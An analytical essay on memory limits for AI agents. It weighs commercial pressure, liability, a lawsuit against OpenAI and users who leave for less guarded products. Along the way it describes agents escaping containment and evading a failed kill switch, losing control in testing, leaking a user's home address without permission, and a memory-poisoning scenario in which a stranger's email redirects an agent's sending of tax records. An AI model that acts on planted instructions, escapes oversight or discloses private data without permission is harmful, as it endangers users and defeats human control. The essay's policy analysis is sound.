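Suppose a dot with no assigned task reads its owner's inbox on Tuesday night and finds a stranger's email giving a new address for the owner's accountant. The dot can't act on the email because its access is read-only. On Friday the owner asks the dot to send the accountant some tax records. If the dot remembers the new address, the main obstacle to the theft is auto-review, which has to detect that the address came from a stranger. A dot without memory would have to look up the accountant's address again, though it might find the same email.

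The best evidence about monitoring comes from the long-running model whose use OpenAI had paused. If the new monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the work may continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it published no counts.

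OpenAI also found that its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs. After it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This comes closer to fixing a fault than anything Microsoft or OpenAI reported when they loosened the earlier limits, because it makes long sessions safer without ending them.

The new safeguards are under the same commercial pressure as the old limits. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguard, which may be true but is hard to check from outside. Any user could see Bing's cap rise from 5 turns to 6, but customers cannot see a change in the threshold at which a monitor stops an agent.

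A monitor also depends on a reliable way to stop the agent. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused some training after a model escaped containment and the kill switch failed. OpenAI later wrote that its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold, although smaller runs continued.

Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta released Muse, but built it on an existing model, having held back a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a day earlier. OpenAI's researchers were worried about Astra's behaviour, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

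### A memory limit still in force

OpenAI has kept one of its memory limits so far. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's improved memory, which draws on past chats, is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a "Regulated Workspace". An administrator can make it available, but it isn't covered by OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract in which a supplier to an American healthcare organisation accepts legal duties for patients' information. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter patients' information when they use the feature.

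The limit has probably lasted because the customer has a reason to keep it. A hospital that turned memory on and let it store patients' details could breach its own legal duties, so its lawyers have more reason to defend the default than OpenAI has to change it. To win the hospital's business by offering memory, a rival would also have to accept legal responsibility for what the memory held.

This limit protects confidentiality. It was not designed to stop an agent's conduct from getting worse, and it is only a default. Members who use improved memory can confine it to a single project, which works like the separate stores Mallen recommends.

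Other business customers get similar defaults. ChatGPT agent was off by default in Enterprise accounts, and Dots is too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

### Two firms and one limit

An invented example shows why a company might drop a limit it would prefer everyone to keep. Two firms sell similar agents, and each decides whether to keep its memory limit. The table shows their yearly profits in millions.

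| | Firm B keeps the limit | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the limit** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **Firm A drops it** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A firm that drops the limit while its rival keeps it takes customers from that rival. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and both spend more on computing and have more accidents.

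Suppose that if firm B keeps its limit, firm A earns 10 by keeping its own and 13 by dropping it. If firm B drops its limit, firm A earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping it. Firm A therefore earns more by dropping its limit, whatever firm B does. Firm B is in the same position, so both drop their limits and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when the managers sincerely believe in the limit.

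Now suppose that a firm without the limit has to pay for the harm it causes. The size of this liability changes the result:

| Liability for dropping the limit | Best choice for each firm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Drop the limit, whatever the rival does | Both drop it and earn between 6 and 8 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Do the opposite of the rival | One drops it and earns between 10 and 11; the other keeps it and earns 6 |
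| Above 3 | Keep the limit, whatever the rival does | Both keep it and earn 10 |

With a liability of 2.5, the firm that drops the limit still earns 10.5 after paying the liability. The careful firm earns 6, and would earn only 5.5 if it dropped the limit too.

These figures assume that the firm is certain to pay. If it expects to be caught only one time in five, the payment must exceed 15 to have the same effect.

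The example also assumes that memory only moves customers from one firm to the other. If it brought new customers into the market, both firms might earn 12 after dropping the limit. They would then have no reason to restore it, although accidents might still harm outsiders. A liability of 4 would reduce their profits to 8 each. Each firm would then do best to copy its rival, keeping the limit if the rival kept it (10 against 9) and dropping it if the rival dropped it (8 against 6). The liability would therefore keep the limit in place only if each firm trusted the other to keep it. Visible limits, such as a cap on turns, would make that trust easier because each firm could check on its rival.

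### What could make dropping a limit expensive

California is trying to impose a liability of this kind, though not over memory. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its safety practices. The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices and public nuisance law.

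The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends mainly on how the court counts violations. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to matter to a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled customers instead, they would total $5 billion.

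California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In the two-firm example, that would take away the 3 million a firm gains when it alone drops the limit, leaving it no better off than if it had kept the limit. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would bind the company even if the penalties were too small to deter it.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A similar argument could one day be made about memory. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that attackers might extract data from an agent's memory. If that happened now, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected it.

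OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That points to a weakness of lawsuits as a remedy, though it doesn't excuse anything. If only one firm is held liable, it is at a disadvantage against rivals that did the same thing and escaped liability. The suit will restrain the whole industry only if other companies expect to be sued too.

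Lawsuits could also discourage openness. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's accusation that the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". A company that looks hard for failures and publishes them gives its opponents more evidence than one that doesn't look. Lighter penalties for promptly reported incidents would reduce this problem.

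Business customers can act faster than courts because they can refuse to buy. Some demand zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps none of their content. The customer can still store years of an agent's notes on its own servers, so this doesn't limit the agent's own memory. Zero retention can even make agents harder to supervise, because a monitor needs a history to recognise a pattern of abuse. OpenAI has previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on systems the customer controls, or in storage the customer holds the keys to. OpenAI's software analyses the content without giving staff access, discards it, and keeps only narrowly defined signs of abuse.

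A customer who cares about memory limits has to ask for them specifically. The contract could require the supplier to leave memory off until the customer turns it on, to give 60 days' notice before loosening any limit, and to supply results from tests run with memory on and off. If enough large customers asked for the same terms, a firm that dropped its limit would lose sales, which would discourage firms from dropping limits just as liability would.

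Security standards can spread such demands, since a customer can require a supplier to meet a standard without working out the details itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning among its ten main risks for AI agents. The list isn't binding, but a buyer can ask how a supplier deals with each entry.

Website owners can also put an agent at a disadvantage. TechSpot reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent had not identified itself properly. Amazon also has commercial reasons to block agents, and is working to block those from Google and OpenAI. Still, an always-on shopping agent is worth much less to its owner if the largest shops block it.

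A California law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. The reminder doesn't limit session length, and a teenager who takes a break can return to the same chat with all the earlier text still in the model's context. A rule meant to stop the model's conduct from drifting would have to require a context reset, which could also remove signs of distress that the model needs to respond appropriately.

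A law could also make the decision for both firms. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would forbid some kinds of AI, but it has not become law. A ban on agents with long-term memory would work in the two-firm example because neither firm could gain by being the first to drop the limit. But such a ban would be hard to write, because it would have to cover ordinary files, such as a coding agent's progress log, or leave an obvious way around it.

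### Users who leave for a less guarded product

A limit can do harm if it drives people to a product with fewer safeguards. Anyone who finds ChatGPT Work's memory too limited can run OpenClaw, which gives an agent free access to all its files, conversations and memory. Shlok considers such free access unsafe for ordinary users and guesses that OpenAI separated ChatGPT Work's memory from its workspace partly as a guardrail. Loosening a guarded agent's memory limit could prevent harm overall if the extra memory attracts people who would otherwise choose an unguarded agent.

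Whether a limit causes more incidents than it prevents depends on how many users leave for a rival and how dangerous that rival is. Suppose that each year a guarded agent causes a serious incident for 1% of its users with the limit and 2% without it, and that an unguarded rival does so for 10%. The limit then backfires if it drives more than one user in nine to the rival. If the rival's rate is only 4%, the limit backfires only if it drives away more than a third of users.

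There is little evidence on how many users would leave a developer that kept its limit after competitors dropped theirs. Bing's users asked for longer chats, but Microsoft didn't say in its announcements how many had stopped using the product. Those who leave may be people who already wanted an agent with fewer restrictions, some of whom would have left anyway.

Companies can also use this argument too freely, because there is nearly always a worse product on the market. OpenAI could justify a looser limit by pointing to Muse, which once gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Meta could point to OpenClaw. Even if each company is right that its own product is safer, the whole market could still become more dangerous every year.

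A default that customers can change avoids some of this trade-off. An administrator who needs improved memory in a regulated workspace can turn it on for certain roles without leaving ChatGPT for a competitor, and everyone else keeps the limit. The company should track how many customers turn it on. If nearly all do, the default protects few people, and the company has to make the agent safe with its memory on.
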